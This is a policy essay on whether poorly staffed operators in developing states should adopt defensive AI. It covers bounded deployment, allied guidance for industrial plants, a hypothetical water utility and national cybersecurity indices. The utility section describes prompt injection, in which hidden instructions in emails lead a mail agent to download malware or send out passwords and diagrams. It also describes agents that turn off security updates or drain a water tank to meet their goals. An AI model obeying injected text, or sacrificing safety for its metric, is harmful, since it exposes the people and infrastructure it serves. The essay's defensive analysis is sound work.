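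The argument depends on what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own server has to lock the room, replace failing disks, install updates, watch for intruders and manage passwords. If it rents only the machine, the provider takes over the building and the hardware. If it rents a finished records program, the provider also updates the software and watches for intruders day and night, but the hospital still has to decide who may log in. The Bank expects organisations with little digital experience to gain the most from large public clouds, since they can concentrate on a short list of controls and leave the rest to the provider's specialists.

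AI resembles cloud services in some respects. A cloud provider spreads the cost of expert work over thousands of customers, and an AI company does the same with a model that can read code or sort alerts. In both cases, the customers with the least capacity have the most to gain, at least in theory. Customers also keep some duties, which may be the ones they perform badly. For example, a thief with a stolen password, like the one who had the pump contractor's, could use it just as easily on a cloud account.

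But moving to the cloud replaces the system that needs protecting, whereas defensive AI usually adds another system beside it. A utility that moves its billing to the cloud can scrap the old server and no longer has to update it. If it buys an AI monitor instead, it keeps the old server and the pump controllers, and its engineer has a new product to set up. A cloud provider can also repair the flaws it finds because it owns the machines, but an AI tool that finds a flaw in a pump controller can't schedule the outage needed to fix it. The cloud never offered much help with operational technology (OT) anyway, since a utility could move its billing abroad while its pumps stayed in town.

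AI carries the same risk of dependence as cloud computing. *Cloud Computing International Security* (2024), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists conflicts between legal jurisdictions and reliance on a few large providers among the cloud's drawbacks. The World Bank thinks governments exaggerate the legal danger, and that ransomware like the attacks on Costa Rica, Tonga and Indonesia is a far greater threat to most developing countries. To limit dependence, its *Unpacking Cloud Cybersecurity* (2024) recommends combining private and public clouds and using more than one provider. That may be harder with AI, because only a few companies make the strongest models and they can decide who gets access. Adrian and colleagues worry about common-mode failure, in which one fault or attack disables many organisations at once because they share a supplier.

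The Bank's case for the cloud also rests on how the arrangement works rather than on a comparison of breaches before and after governments moved. Renting reduces the number of specialists a state needs but does not eliminate the need for them, and the Bank says states must still invest in security skills and international connections.

A monitoring service is a closer match to the cloud. An outside team uses AI to watch the utility's network and calls when something is wrong, so the customer gets people as well as software. Security firms now give rural American waterworks free monitoring that works roughly this way.

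### Multiplying staff and replacing them

Gorsky argues that AI tools that make one defender as productive as many are worth most in places that struggle to fill a security team, but are also hardest to use there, since a defensive tool "does not operate itself". Both can be true because AI can either make existing staff more productive or replace missing staff by finishing some jobs without a person. Whether the weakest states gain the most depends on how much work AI can do without a person.

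Suppose a security alert takes 30 minutes to investigate by hand, and an AI assistant cuts this to 5 minutes by collecting the records and drafting a conclusion for a person to check. Each hour of staff time then covers 12 alerts instead of 2. Each week, a bank receives 1,000 alerts and its ten analysts work a combined 400 hours. A water utility receives 100, and its engineer can spare 4 hours. A clinic also receives 100 but has nobody to investigate them.

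| Operator | Staff hours | Alerts a week | Handled by hand | Handled with the assistant | Handled if software also closes half of all alerts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 400 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Water utility | 4 | 100 | 8 | 48 | 98 |
| Clinic | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

With the assistant alone, the number of alerts handled is staff hours multiplied by alerts handled per hour. The assistant raises the hourly rate from 2 to 12, but the clinic has no staff hours, so it would handle no alerts however fast the assistant was. The utility goes from handling 8% of its alerts to 48%. The bank gains less, going from 80% to 100%, because it runs out of alerts to handle. The assistant therefore helps thinly staffed operators more than well-staffed ones, which supports the case for compensation, but it does not help operators with no staff, who need it most.

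Replacement adds a separate term for the alerts that software closes without anyone's help. The last column assumes that software closes half of all alerts, an invented figure, which raises the number handled at the clinic from none to 50. Trials of defensive AI can show how large the share is. Handling half the alerts doesn't make the clinic half protected, because software probably closes the routine ones most easily and an intruder needs only one of the remaining 50 to go unread.

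Reports of success with defensive AI often come from organisations that use it to extend the capacity they already have. In the transcript of *Critical Secure-Infra-AI-Structure in Developing Countries* (2024), a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, Hafiz Muhammad Farooq, a security specialist at a company with millions of devices worldwide, said the company could not employ hundreds of analysts and had to let AI examine events instead. The company can do this because it has staff to run the system and deal with what it finds. Farooq also named the shortage of people who understand industrial protocols as one of the main weaknesses of infrastructure in developing countries. Aldasoro and colleagues cite research that also suggests the value of in-house expertise, in which firms that developed AI themselves as well as installing it were more resilient to cyber risk than firms that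 only installed it.

The more hopeful version of the argument is that the skills themselves are within reach. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies* (2025) records a discussion at the same forum's meeting in June 2025. Ram Mohan, an executive at the internet domain company Identity Digital, argued that cyber defence with AI depends mainly on knowledge, so a developing economy that trains people well could overtake richer ones. Christopher Painter, a former US cyber diplomat, worried that talk of AI would crowd out basics that many of these countries still lack, such as a national incident response team and trained police. The panellists agreed that skilled people were the main constraint. Mohan's approach therefore depends on training, which takes time, and it doesn't help a state that wants AI because it cannot find people to train.

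A state can help clinics that have no security staff by pooling analysts in a sector team. Five analysts working a combined 200 hours a week can investigate 400 alerts by hand, enough to cover four operators the size of the water utility. With the AI assistant, they can investigate 2,400, enough for 24 operators. In a country that can hire five such specialists but not thirty, the assistant lets the team cover most of a province instead of a district. Each operator would still have to send the team its records and authorize someone on site to cut a connection whenever the team calls, day or night.

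## The case for limited adoption, decided system by system

Advocates of limited adoption think that when a badly defended operator should adopt AI depends on the AI system, so the dispute between supporters of foundations first and of AI as compensation has no single answer. The vendor at the hypothetical water utility is selling a forecast and a pump controller under one name, possibly running on the same model. A wrong forecast wastes some electricity, but a wrong command to the pumps could leave 80,000 people without water.

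Supporters of limited adoption would therefore ask how much authority each system holds and whether people can undo its mistakes in time. The answer depends on the service as well as the software. A clerk can correct a wrong bill next week, but nobody can recall a sent email or remove chlorine from water that people have already drunk. Limited adoption is meant to break, by rule, the link between capability and authority that causes Choi's deployment paradox.

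### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give the most precise definition of bounded deployment. In their definition, the operator deliberately limits an AI system's authority, its connections to other systems and its "consequence radius", meaning how far the damage spreads if the system fails.

For example, a tool that corrects customers' water bills might have permission to open only billing records. It never holds the password to the billing system. It sends each request to a small separate program, which checks the request against fixed rules and then carries it out or refuses. Thapa and colleagues call this mediated tool access. A clerk has to approve any refund above, say, $50. The tool has no connection to the water plant, and the clerk can restore yesterday's bills if today's are wrong.

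An AI system's authority can also grow in stages. It might begin by only reading data, then make recommendations, and later act with a person's approval. Thapa and colleagues want bounded deployment to be the default for actions that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. They put little trust in nominal oversight, since an operator can't use a stop button well if the AI acts faster than the operator can follow. They would measure the time from the first unsafe action until somebody contains it, including the time spent checking the alert and finding someone authorized to decide.

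The case for limited adoption rests on engineering reasoning. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and list architectures for bounded deployment among the open research problems. They do not compare losses between operators that limited their AI and operators that didn't.

### The allied guidance on AI in plants

CISA and its eight partner agencies published the most detailed official version for operational technology (OT) in December 2025. Compliance is voluntary. Their four principles amount to the following:

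1. Staff should understand the AI before they depend on it. The agencies want crews to practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a temperature reading or their own senses.
2. The operator should ask whether it needs AI at all, or whether an established technology would do. In the agencies' worked example, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and decides beforehand what would count as success, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs.
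3. Named people should answer for the system, and they should test it away from the running plant first. The agencies concede that current international AI standards mostly fit office systems.
4. People should be able to oversee the AI and do without it. Emergency plans have to cover its failure as well as attacks on it.

The agencies also place kinds of AI on the levels of the Purdue model. The table applies their examples to the utility.

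| Level | At the utility | AI the agencies describe there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pumps, valves and sensors | Readings that train models or reveal deviations |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers | Small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | The control-room screen | Predictive models that warn of early equipment trouble |
| 3 | The historian | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions |
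| 4–5 | The office | Large language models and agents for office work, and analysis of exported plant data |

AI systems are typically narrower the closer they are to the pumps, though this pattern is not a set of permissions. An engineer can test a small model that sorts vibrations into normal and abnormal by running it on years of past readings. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, usually have some randomness built in, so the same question can produce different answers.

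The agencies' firmest statement is that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. More accurate models could weaken that objection. But the agencies also hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, which means keeping the physical process from hurting people, and greater accuracy would not change that responsibility.

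Much of the guidance covers what buyers should demand from vendors. The buyer should learn what AI a product contains and where the model runs, and the vendor should have to report any sign that the AI gives improper advice. The contract should settle whether the vendor may train on the plant's data, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and when the operator can switch the AI features off. A utility with one engineer is unlikely to win these terms from a large manufacturer, but a ministry that negotiates once on behalf of all waterworks has a better chance.

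As a failsafe, the agencies want operators to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant stops using it. They urge particular caution with AI that directly influences control, since trouble can escalate before anyone notices. The AI should also appear in the logs under its own identity, so an investigator can tell its commands from a person's.

### Estonia's version for a whole state

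*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts a whole country's systems in a similar way. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs published the white paper in June 2026 as a contribution to debate, so it isn't law.

Raieste and colleagues begin by identifying the functions that must not fail, which they call the minimum viable state. A function belongs there only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten something like life, public order or the payment system, and if it cannot acceptably run in a reduced form. They want parliament to set the list in law and limit its length. The second tier is essential services that can run in a reduced state for hours or days, and the third is the wider economy. They put water control in the top tier but water companies in the second, so one utility can belong to both, with its pumps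 held to a stricter standard than its billing.

Every top-tier function needs a register of what it depends on and an alternative that staff have used, because an untested fallback cannot be relied on.

Their next step is to harden what they call the trust backbone, the services used to tell a genuine person, signature or record from a false one. These include digital identity, official registers and secure data exchange. They are valuable targets, so no single failure should bring down more than one layer. In 2017 a flaw in the chips of Estonian identity cards forced the suspension of certificates on some 750,000 cards, and the country kept working because people had another way to prove who they were. AI agents would have to use the backbone too, with credentials issued for one job and revoked afterwards.

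The third step is a mandatory security baseline. A system without the required controls fails, regardless of the rest of its risk assessment. For systems a country can't do without, independent auditors would replace self-assessment. The regulator could also suspend an unsafe system or force it onto its tested fallback, much as an aviation authority grounds aircraft. That power would be limited in time and open to challenge in court.

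The baseline puts the Estonian authors close to the "foundations first" position, but they don't ask anyone to delay defensive AI. They would let it sort alerts and contain low-consequence incidents on its own, within rules set in advance. Taking a hospital or payment system offline is an act of public authority that must be lawful, reversible and explainable, and they see that requirement as the limit on what defensive AI can do.

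The white paper says little about how much authority operational AI should have, so applying its tiers to that question is an inference. A system's tier alone can't determine the AI's authority, because a forecaster that only reads exported data does little harm even in a top-tier system. Estonia has been refining its defences since a national-scale attack in 2007, and it already had the identity services and regulator that the plan relies on. A poorer state could copy the first step, choosing what must not fail, fairly cheaply because it takes meetings more than equipment, but the backbone would cost far more.

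### Three proposals at one utility

Suppose the hypothetical utility is now considering three offers. The engineer has not yet closed the contractor's login, divided the network or tested the backup.

| | Leak forecaster | Mail and file assistant | Pump agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads exported pressure and flow data | Reads all staff mail and files, sends messages, edits documents | Changes pump settings through the controllers |
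| Worst outcome | Crews dig in the wrong streets | A hostile email makes it send out passwords and network diagrams | The town loses pressure, or an intruder runs the pumps through it |
| Controls needed | One-way export, a check on site before digging | Its own account, one mailbox, drafts only, no plant documents | Limits it can't change, human approval, a divided network, practised manual operation |
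| Decision | Accept | Accept a much smaller version | Refuse control, consider advice |

**The leak forecaster.** CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often the real problem occurs. Suppose ten of the network's 210 pipe sections are leaking. The forecaster finds eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 200 sound sections, which is ten more. Ten of its 18 warnings are wrong, but the crew has 18 places to check instead of 210, and a worker with a listening device can check each one before anybody digs. The utility can ignore the forecaster if it performs badly.

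The forecaster also doesn't make the open gateway worse, as long as the plant sends data out and nothing connects back in. The most likely mistake is giving the vendor's technicians a remote login to adjust the model, which would create another way in like the pump contractor's.

**The assistant.** An attacker who takes over the assistant could reach the utility's pumps, because the engineer's mail probably contains the contractor's password and a plan of the network. This risk is easy to miss because the assistant is an office tool and looks like the safer of the two remaining offers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, describes attackers hiding instructions in emails to make an agent that monitors mail download malicious software, which is called prompt injection. It also gives an email assistant that can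 write to any inbox as an example of excessive permission.

The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Under this rule, an assistant could read the shared mailbox for customer enquiries and draft replies for a clerk to send. Customers' messages contain some personal details, so the clerk should keep anything about debts or illness out of the mailbox. Wider access should wait until the passwords and diagrams have been moved elsewhere and the backup has worked in a test, because an assistant with permission to edit files could damage them.

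A pump agent told to cut the electricity bill might let the tank run low to avoid buying power at peak prices. The Australian guide describes a similar failure, in which an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

Whether people could undo such an error depends on how much time they have. If each of the 80,000 residents uses 150 litres a day, the town draws 500 cubic metres an hour on average. The tank holds 6,000 cubic metres, of which the fire service needs 2,000 in reserve. If the agent stops the pumps when the tank is full, the level reaches the reserve after eight hours. An alarm at 4,000 cubic metres would leave four hours for somebody to wake up, reach the pumping station and start the pumps by hand. The error is probably reversible if the person on call has practised this, but not if the utility's engineer sleeps with the phone off. Errors in chlorine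 dosing leave much less time, so the agent should have no access to it.

The utility refuses to give the agent control for now, but it could still take the agent's advice and have an operator approve a pumping schedule each morning. That might capture much of the saving, since electricity prices and household demand follow a fairly regular daily pattern. If the advice proves good over a year, the utility could let the agent choose pumping times by itself, while the existing controllers still start the pumps whenever the tank falls below a fixed level.

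The same reasoning favours some defensive AI. A tool that cuts off the contractor's session at three in the morning will sometimes interrupt honest work, but that mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, so the tool could act alone. It wouldn't need administrator rights if a separate small program, able only to disable remote logins, did the disconnecting. The case is weaker for a tool that shuts down controllers when it suspects an intruder, because its mistakes could do more harm and be harder to undo. Limited adoption can therefore allow much of what supporters of AI as compensation for weak security want, without giving software control over everything.

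### The capacity that limits require

Deciding system by system requires staff who can assess each system. The industrial contributors that CISA and its partners thank by name are the oil company BP and five technology and security firms. The Australian guide lists 18 security prerequisites for AI agents in an appendix, including threat modelling and credentials that expire when a job ends. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies issued ten further voluntary practices in October.

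Many operators in rich countries can't keep up with this either. According to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, more than 97% of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and many have minimal technical staff. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that attackers recently hit hundreds of US water systems in at least 12 states. Much of the affected equipment should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and sat on unsegmented networks.

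Peterson (2024) argues in *Water Hysteria and Reality* that official advice is wrong for the smallest utilities. A waterworks serving a few hundred people uses automation to save effort and can usually run by hand. Peterson thinks it should keep that ability and refuse even attractive upgrades that would make it depend on automation, because it probably couldn't afford the security it would then need. Putting 20 to 40 security controls in place would be a poor use of its money. This is a good argument for villages and a reason for them to turn down the pump agent permanently. It applies less well to a town of 80,000, which would need many more people to run everything by hand for weeks.

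Suppose the engineer reviews the pump agent's permissions for two hours a month, reads its logs for an hour a week and spends an eight-hour day each quarter rehearsing manual operation. Even this modest routine takes 24 + 52 + 32 = 108 hours a year. The engineer can spare only four hours a week, or 208 a year, so one agent takes more than half the time the utility had hoped to spend on security alerts. Checking that the forecaster's data still flow only one way might take an hour a month. The time needed to supervise AI therefore rises steeply with its authority, which is probably the best practical reason for a thinly staffed operator to keep that authority small.

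Some controls may also exist only on paper. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Operators with no security staff, few of whom answer such surveys, probably do worse. Human approval can also become less effective when a tired operator agrees to everything the system proposes. Permissions tend to grow too. The Australian guide describes an organisation that checked its AI purchasing agent's broad access only on the day of installation. An attacker who later broke into a minor tool connected to the agent could approve payments, and the logs looked normal.

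A state can reduce the work by deciding on classes of system instead of individual products. It could allow without review any tool that reads exported data, and forbid AI from sending commands to critical equipment unless a national team has approved that installation. The few specialists would then review only the dangerous cases. The state could write these rules into purchasing contracts, which Raieste and colleagues consider cheaper than a regulator that must intervene repeatedly. Officials who take a commission would still find ways around them.

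### A short list of preconditions

Operators with few staff need a shorter list than any of these agencies offers. WaterISAC's *Cybersecurity Fundamentals Small System Compendium* (2024) has eight parts, written for small American water systems, and suggests consulting outside service providers about them. At the hypothetical utility, that could mean asking the pump contractor to check the pump contractor's own login. A workable minimum might be:

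1. Plant equipment is not reachable from the public internet, and data for the AI leave the plant one way.
2. The AI has its own account with only the permissions its task needs, and the operator can switch it off without the vendor's help.
3. Every remote or administrative login needs a second proof of identity.
4. Somebody has restored the service's data from a backup kept offline.
5. Within the past year, staff have run the service without the AI for as long as a replacement would take to arrive.

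The forecaster needs only the first two, and the assistant needs the first four. Any AI that acts on the plant needs all five, plus limits in the controllers that the AI can't change.

This list is an editorial judgement based on the allied guidance, the Estonian baseline and Peterson's objection. No agency has published or endorsed it, and nobody has tested whether operators that meet it suffer less harm. The omission of patching is the easiest to criticise. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), issued at the end of November, includes prompt security updates among its first actions, along with reducing internet exposure, strengthening logins and minimising permissions. Operators that can patch and read logs should do both, but the list leaves them out because they need staff every week, and a rule gives no protection if the utility breaks it from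 the first month.

The vendor also shouldn't make this choice, and neither should the utility's managers alone, since they see the electricity savings every month and may never see a breach. A national or sector team could check the five points on a short visit. One inspector visiting four operators a week would cover about 200 a year, though a state would have to find and pay that inspector before it approved its first pump agent.

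## Do capacity scores show which states are ready?

Inspecting operators one by one is slow, so a government or donor that wants to tie AI adoption to readiness may use an existing score. Three widely used capacity indices score or rate states' cybersecurity arrangements, drawing on governments' answers to a questionnaire, workshops, or published documents. Their compilers do not check whether a particular hospital can restore its files.

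### How the three indices work

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs the index with the widest coverage. Its *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) rates 194 countries on five "pillars" worth 20 points each: laws, technical measures, organisation, capacity development (such as training and awareness) and cooperation. A government answers yes, partly or no to 83 questions and backs its answers with a document, link or photo. "Partly" earns half the points of "yes". According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), 152 governments returned the questionnaire. For the other 42 countries, ITU staff searched public sources and gave each government a chance to correct the result. About 90% of the 140 experts who helped set the weights worked for governments.

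ITU sorts the totals into five tiers.

| Tier | ITU's name for it | Score out of 100 | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-modelling | 95 or more | 46 |
| 2 | Advancing | 85 to under 95 | 29 |
| 3 | Establishing | 55 to under 85 | 49 |
| 4 | Evolving | 20 to under 55 | 56 |
| 5 | Building | Under 20 | 14 |

The 105 countries in tiers 3 and 4 have mostly expanded their online services but still need to build in security, according to ITU's *Countries strengthening cybersecurity efforts, but increased action still required* (2024). Worldwide, 132 countries have a national cybersecurity strategy, up from 107 in the 2021 edition, and 139 have a national incident response team, up from 109. The average least developed country has reached the level many other developing countries were at in 2021. But only 46% of low-income countries have a working national response team, compared with 89%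 of high-income ones.

ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules data collection for August to December 2026 and tentatively sets publication for late 2027. Until then, anyone who uses the index to judge readiness is relying on answers from 2023 and 2024.

Oxford's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM) covers five dimensions, which are policy and strategy; culture and society; education, training and skills; laws and regulation; and standards, organisations and technologies. Each dimension is divided into factors, and each factor into aspects. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil-society groups, then rate each aspect as start-up, formative, established, strategic or dynamic. Workshops have an advantage over a questionnaire filled in by one ministry, because if a regulator wrongly claims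 that hospitals report breaches, another participant may correct it. But reviews are infrequent. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* reports that the Oxford centre and its partners have carried out a little over 120 in more than 85 countries, an average of fewer than two per country.

The third is the National Cyber Security Index (NCSI), which the e-Governance Academy, a foundation in Estonia, compiles for 154 countries using 49 indicators. Its staff update it continuously and accept only public evidence, so a government that meets a requirement but does not publish the proof gets no points for it. Anyone can therefore check an NCSI score, but not a score in ITU's index, because ITU keeps governments' evidence confidential.

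The e-Governance Academy's *Costa Rica* (2026) illustrates what earns points. The country receives three points because a decree names the ministry in charge of cybersecurity, and three more because at least one university offers a master's degree in the subject. It gets none of the three points available for having a regular national coordination committee, because the Academy lists no evidence of one.

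### What a high score means

ITU warns that its Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI) "does not measure the quality of actions", only whether they exist, partly exist or don't exist. ITU's user guidance gives "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement.

Adding the pillar scores together makes the problem worse, because strong pillars can make up for a weak one. A state with full marks for laws, organisation, capacity development and cooperation, but only 5 of 20 for technical measures, would score 85 and fall in tier 2. A ministry that allowed AI in waterworks in any tier 2 country would allow it there, even though the state has little technical capacity.

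Tier 1 is stricter, because a state there can lose at most five points in total and so must score at least 15 of 20 in every pillar. Indonesia is in tier 1, yet The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that in June 2026 it still had no cybersecurity act and that its national cyber agency had long held broad responsibilities with little legal authority. This is possible because ITU's legal pillar covers many kinds of rules, including those on data protection and online crime, and a law still in preparation earns half the points. ITU also found it hard to verify claims that a general law applied to cybersecurity.

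Some commitments exist mainly on paper. While checking the answers, ITU found that many countries had joined international cybersecurity agreements that their own contact officials didn't know about. Of the 132 national strategies, only 85 cover critical infrastructure, involve outside stakeholders, plan for regular revision and include an action plan.

ITU's report also has rare figures on the actual use of a security control. DNSSEC is a set of checks that makes it harder for attackers to send people to a fake site when they look up a real address. In late 2023, about 13% of internet providers in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet countries, had implemented it, compared with 1.5% in Asia and the Pacific and 0.4% in Africa. Yet no CIS country is in tier 1, while Asia and the Pacific has 11, and Africa advanced more on the index than any other region between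 2021 and 2024. DNSSEC is only one control, and not the one a small waterworks needs most, but a region's tiers are evidently a poor guide to whether its providers have installed it.

*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* makes a related criticism of the Oxford model. One of the paper's two authors helped carry out such reviews. The paper calls the problem the "last-mile governance gap". Jordan, for example, has a data protection law and a national strategy, but a domestic worker in Amman may not know that a camera in the living room streams to her employer's phone, or where she could complain. A country can also reach the "established" stage for public awareness by running a campaign, regardless of what share of the population it reached. The authors consider this a limit of scope, not a flaw, because the model's designers built it to assess institutions.

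The paper is about households, so applying it to operators is an inference, but the two situations seem similar. A state may have a response team that meets every criterion while the hypothetical water utility's only engineer has never heard of it. The paper cites reviews in Uganda which found that national progress had outpaced what happened on the ground.

A low score is often a reliable warning, since a country without a response team can't send one to an incident. But a low score can also mean that a government didn't take part or publish much. Liechtenstein is in ITU's fourth tier along with Haiti and South Sudan, and New Zealand is in the third. ITU acknowledges that collecting data without a country's help may affect that country's score.

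Capacity scores influence governments as well as donors. Countries have begun to include ITU's measures in their national plans, which ITU welcomes. If permission to use AI also depended on a country's tier, ministries would have even more reason to write the documents that earn points. Under ITU's present boundaries, 30 countries would have been in tier 1 in the previous edition, and 46 are there now. Because the boundaries are fixed, a rule based on them would let more countries qualify as more governments completed the paperwork.

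### The scores of five breached states

The table gives the scores of five states whose public systems suffered serious breaches. ITU collected the data for its 2024 index in 2023 and 2024. Exact ITU totals for two of the states come from the Internet Society's *Costa Rica* and the Albanian Times' *Albania rises 23 spots in Global Cybersecurity Ranking*.

| State and breach | ITU index 2024 | Other scores | Scores that predate the breach |
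|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica: ransomware in government systems, 2022 | Tier 3 (75.07) | CMM: stage 1 of 5 for protecting critical infrastructure (2020). NCSI: 63.33 (October 2026) | CMM only |
| Albania: attack on government systems by Iranian state-backed hackers, 2022 | Tier 2 (86.51) | ITU's previous edition: 64.32. NCSI: 98.33 (August 2026) | ITU's previous edition only |
| Indonesia: ransomware at a national data centre, 2024 | Tier 1 (95 or more) | NCSI: 63.64 (2023), 47.50 (2025) | NCSI 2023, and probably most of ITU's data |
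| South Africa: ports company, 2021; national health laboratories, 2024 | Tier 2 (85 to under 95) | NCSI: 1 of 7 points for policy (October 2021), no recent total | None for 2021; NCSI and probably most of ITU's data for 2024 |
| Mexico: AI-assisted theft of government data, from December 2025 | Tier 2 (85 to under 95) | NCSI: 38.33 (apparently 2025) | Both, probably |

A high tier did not guarantee safety, since Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa all had breaches around or after the time ITU rated them highly. The table includes only breached states, so it can't show whether tier 1 countries suffer fewer breaches than tier 3 countries. That would also require the number of countries in each tier that had no breach.

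Costa Rica's 2020 rating is the only one in the table that looks like a warning. The country scored three out of five for writing a cybersecurity strategy but only one for critical infrastructure protection, crisis management and cyber defence, according to Statista's *Costa Rica's cybersecurity policy and strategy maturity level as of 2020*. Two years later, ransomware caused a national crisis. This suggests that ratings for particular fields may be more informative than a national total. But this is a single case, and a fair test would have to count the states with equally poor ratings that had no crisis.

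Albania's scores rose after its breach. The e-Governance Academy's *Albania* (2026) shows it ranked first in the world on the NCSI in August 2026, and it gained 22 points between the last two editions of ITU's index. Much of this improvement is probably real, because the attack gave the government a reason to act, and the evidence includes a cybersecurity law passed in 2024. But Vanchoski (2026) describes a national cyber authority that still depends on a limited pool of specialists and on outside technical help. The e-Governance Academy, which produces the NCSI scores, supplies some of that help through an EU project covered in the EU Delegation to Albania's *Cybersecurity in Albania in a new era*. The published evidence reduces the concern about a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

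If governments build capacity in response to breaches, the states with the worst breach histories may have some of the best current scores. Comparing today's scores with past breaches could then make it look as though capacity causes attacks.

Indonesia's fall on the NCSI is also hard to interpret, because the Academy changed the index between 2023 and 2025. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia tumbles in cybersecurity ranking* (2026) reports that the country dropped from 48th place in 2023 to 84th of 136 in 2025, and that experts called for business leaders and regulators to change their thinking. The policy section was worth 7 points in Indonesia's April 2023 entry but is worth 15 in other countries' 2026 entries. Indonesia could have dropped without losing any capacity, just by meeting fewer of the new requirements.

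### When the indices disagree

Mexico is in ITU's second-highest tier but scores 38.33 out of 100 on the NCSI. Many other countries have similar gaps. The e-Governance Academy's table of 104 countries, apparently from 2025, includes 29 of ITU's 46 top-tier states. Six of them score below 60 on the NCSI, including Qatar at 40.83 and Rwanda at 47.50. Moldova, Bulgaria and Ukraine, all in ITU's third tier, score above 80. A donor requiring tier 1 would approve AI projects in Qatar and reject them in Ukraine, while a donor requiring 60 points on the NCSI would do the opposite.

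AI readiness indices don't reliably show which states are ready, because they often disagree. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* cites a comparison of seven leading indices that found average correlations between them of only 33 to 47%. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, one index accounts for about 11 to 22% of the variation in another. The comparison attributes part of the disagreement to national averages, which hide wide gaps between town and country or rich and poor. A government could probably find an index that rates it as ready. Check Point, a security company, has also published a 2026 ranking that compares countries' adoption of AI with their preparedness, but the company sells protection to governments that feel unprepared, so its ranking is a poor basis for public rules.

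### Income, internet use and incident counts

Rich countries can afford more security staff, but they also have more systems worth attacking. Any study of whether capacity prevents breaches has to separate these effects. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* reports a step towards this by Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González, researchers connected with the Oxford centre. Using data from 78 nations, they found that level of development and scale of internet use explained most of the regional differences in scores for cyber culture and society. This does not show whether high scores prevent breaches, but it does suggest that a rule based on such scores would partly be a test of national income, and would hold poor countries back for being poor.

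ITU's index is somewhat different. ITU found that scores on it do not necessarily rise with its own measure of countries' digital development. Some countries with little connectivity have been active on cybersecurity, while some well-connected ones lack many of the basic measures. ITU considers these well-connected countries riskier because their citizens are already online.

Incident counts would be a poor test of any of these scores. Estonia is among the top scorers on both ITU's index and the NCSI, yet it registered a record 10,185 cyber incidents in 2025, according to *Cyber Security in Estonia* (2026), a yearbook from the state's information system authority, RIA. Most were fraud, phishing and malicious redirects. The number may be so high partly because Estonians notice incidents and know where to report them.

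Suppose one state suffers 1,000 intrusions a year and detects 80% of them, while a weaker state suffers 500 and detects 10%. The first reports 800 and the second 50. A researcher who compared these reports with capacity scores would conclude that capacity increases intrusions. Controlling for income and internet use would not fully correct the error, because detection also differs between equally rich countries. The researcher would need capacity scores from before each breach and a measure of harm that is hard to miss, such as the number of days hospitals or payment systems were down.

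### Measuring operators instead of states

South Africa's auditor-general took a more direct approach, assessing the cybersecurity controls of 70 national and provincial government bodies for the 2024/25 financial year. It found notable weaknesses in nearly two-thirds of them, according to *Gaping holes in South African government cyber defences* (McLeod, 2026). Penetration testers, who are hired to attack a system with permission, got into several of the government's networks. ITU's tier 2 rating for the country does not reflect these findings.

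Three measurements at the level of the operator would tell a government more about readiness for AI than a national score does.

A tested restore is probably the best of them. An inspector asks the operator to recover a real file or system from an offline backup and records whether it works and how long it takes. The test needs no logs, is hard to fake in front of a witness, and gives direct evidence of whether the operator could recover if an attacker or a badly behaved AI system damaged its data.

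Patch delay is the time between a patch's release and its installation. A simple measure is the share of office computers still unpatched after 30 days, counting only flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Plant equipment takes longer to patch, so it needs a separate figure. An operator with no list of its devices can't calculate either figure, which is itself useful to know.

Detection time, the interval between an intruder's arrival and somebody noticing, is the easiest of the three to misread because it leaves out intruders nobody finds. An operator that catches two of ten intruders after three days and never finds the other eight has an average detection time of three days. That looks much better than the average for an operator that catches all ten after twenty days. An operator that keeps no logs may have no detection time at all. A staged intrusion avoids the problem, because the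 testers know when they got in and can record whether anyone noticed.

A state can estimate how many operators are ready by testing a small sample. Suppose a province has 200 clinics and waterworks, and an inspector picks 40 at random and watches each one try to restore its data. If ten succeed, the best estimate is that 25% of all 200 could do it, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Even at the top of that range, most operators in the province would lose their data in a ransomware attack. At four visits a week, the exercise would take one inspector ten weeks, and it would also show which of the 40 were ready.

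Governments rarely publish such figures, for several likely reasons. Many operators have never measured them. A list of clinics that cannot restore their files would help ransomware gangs. Officials also have little to gain from publishing bad results, whereas a new strategy earns points on every index. The NCSI counts only public evidence, which encourages governments to publish laws but gives no credit for a successful test that an operator has good reason to keep secret.

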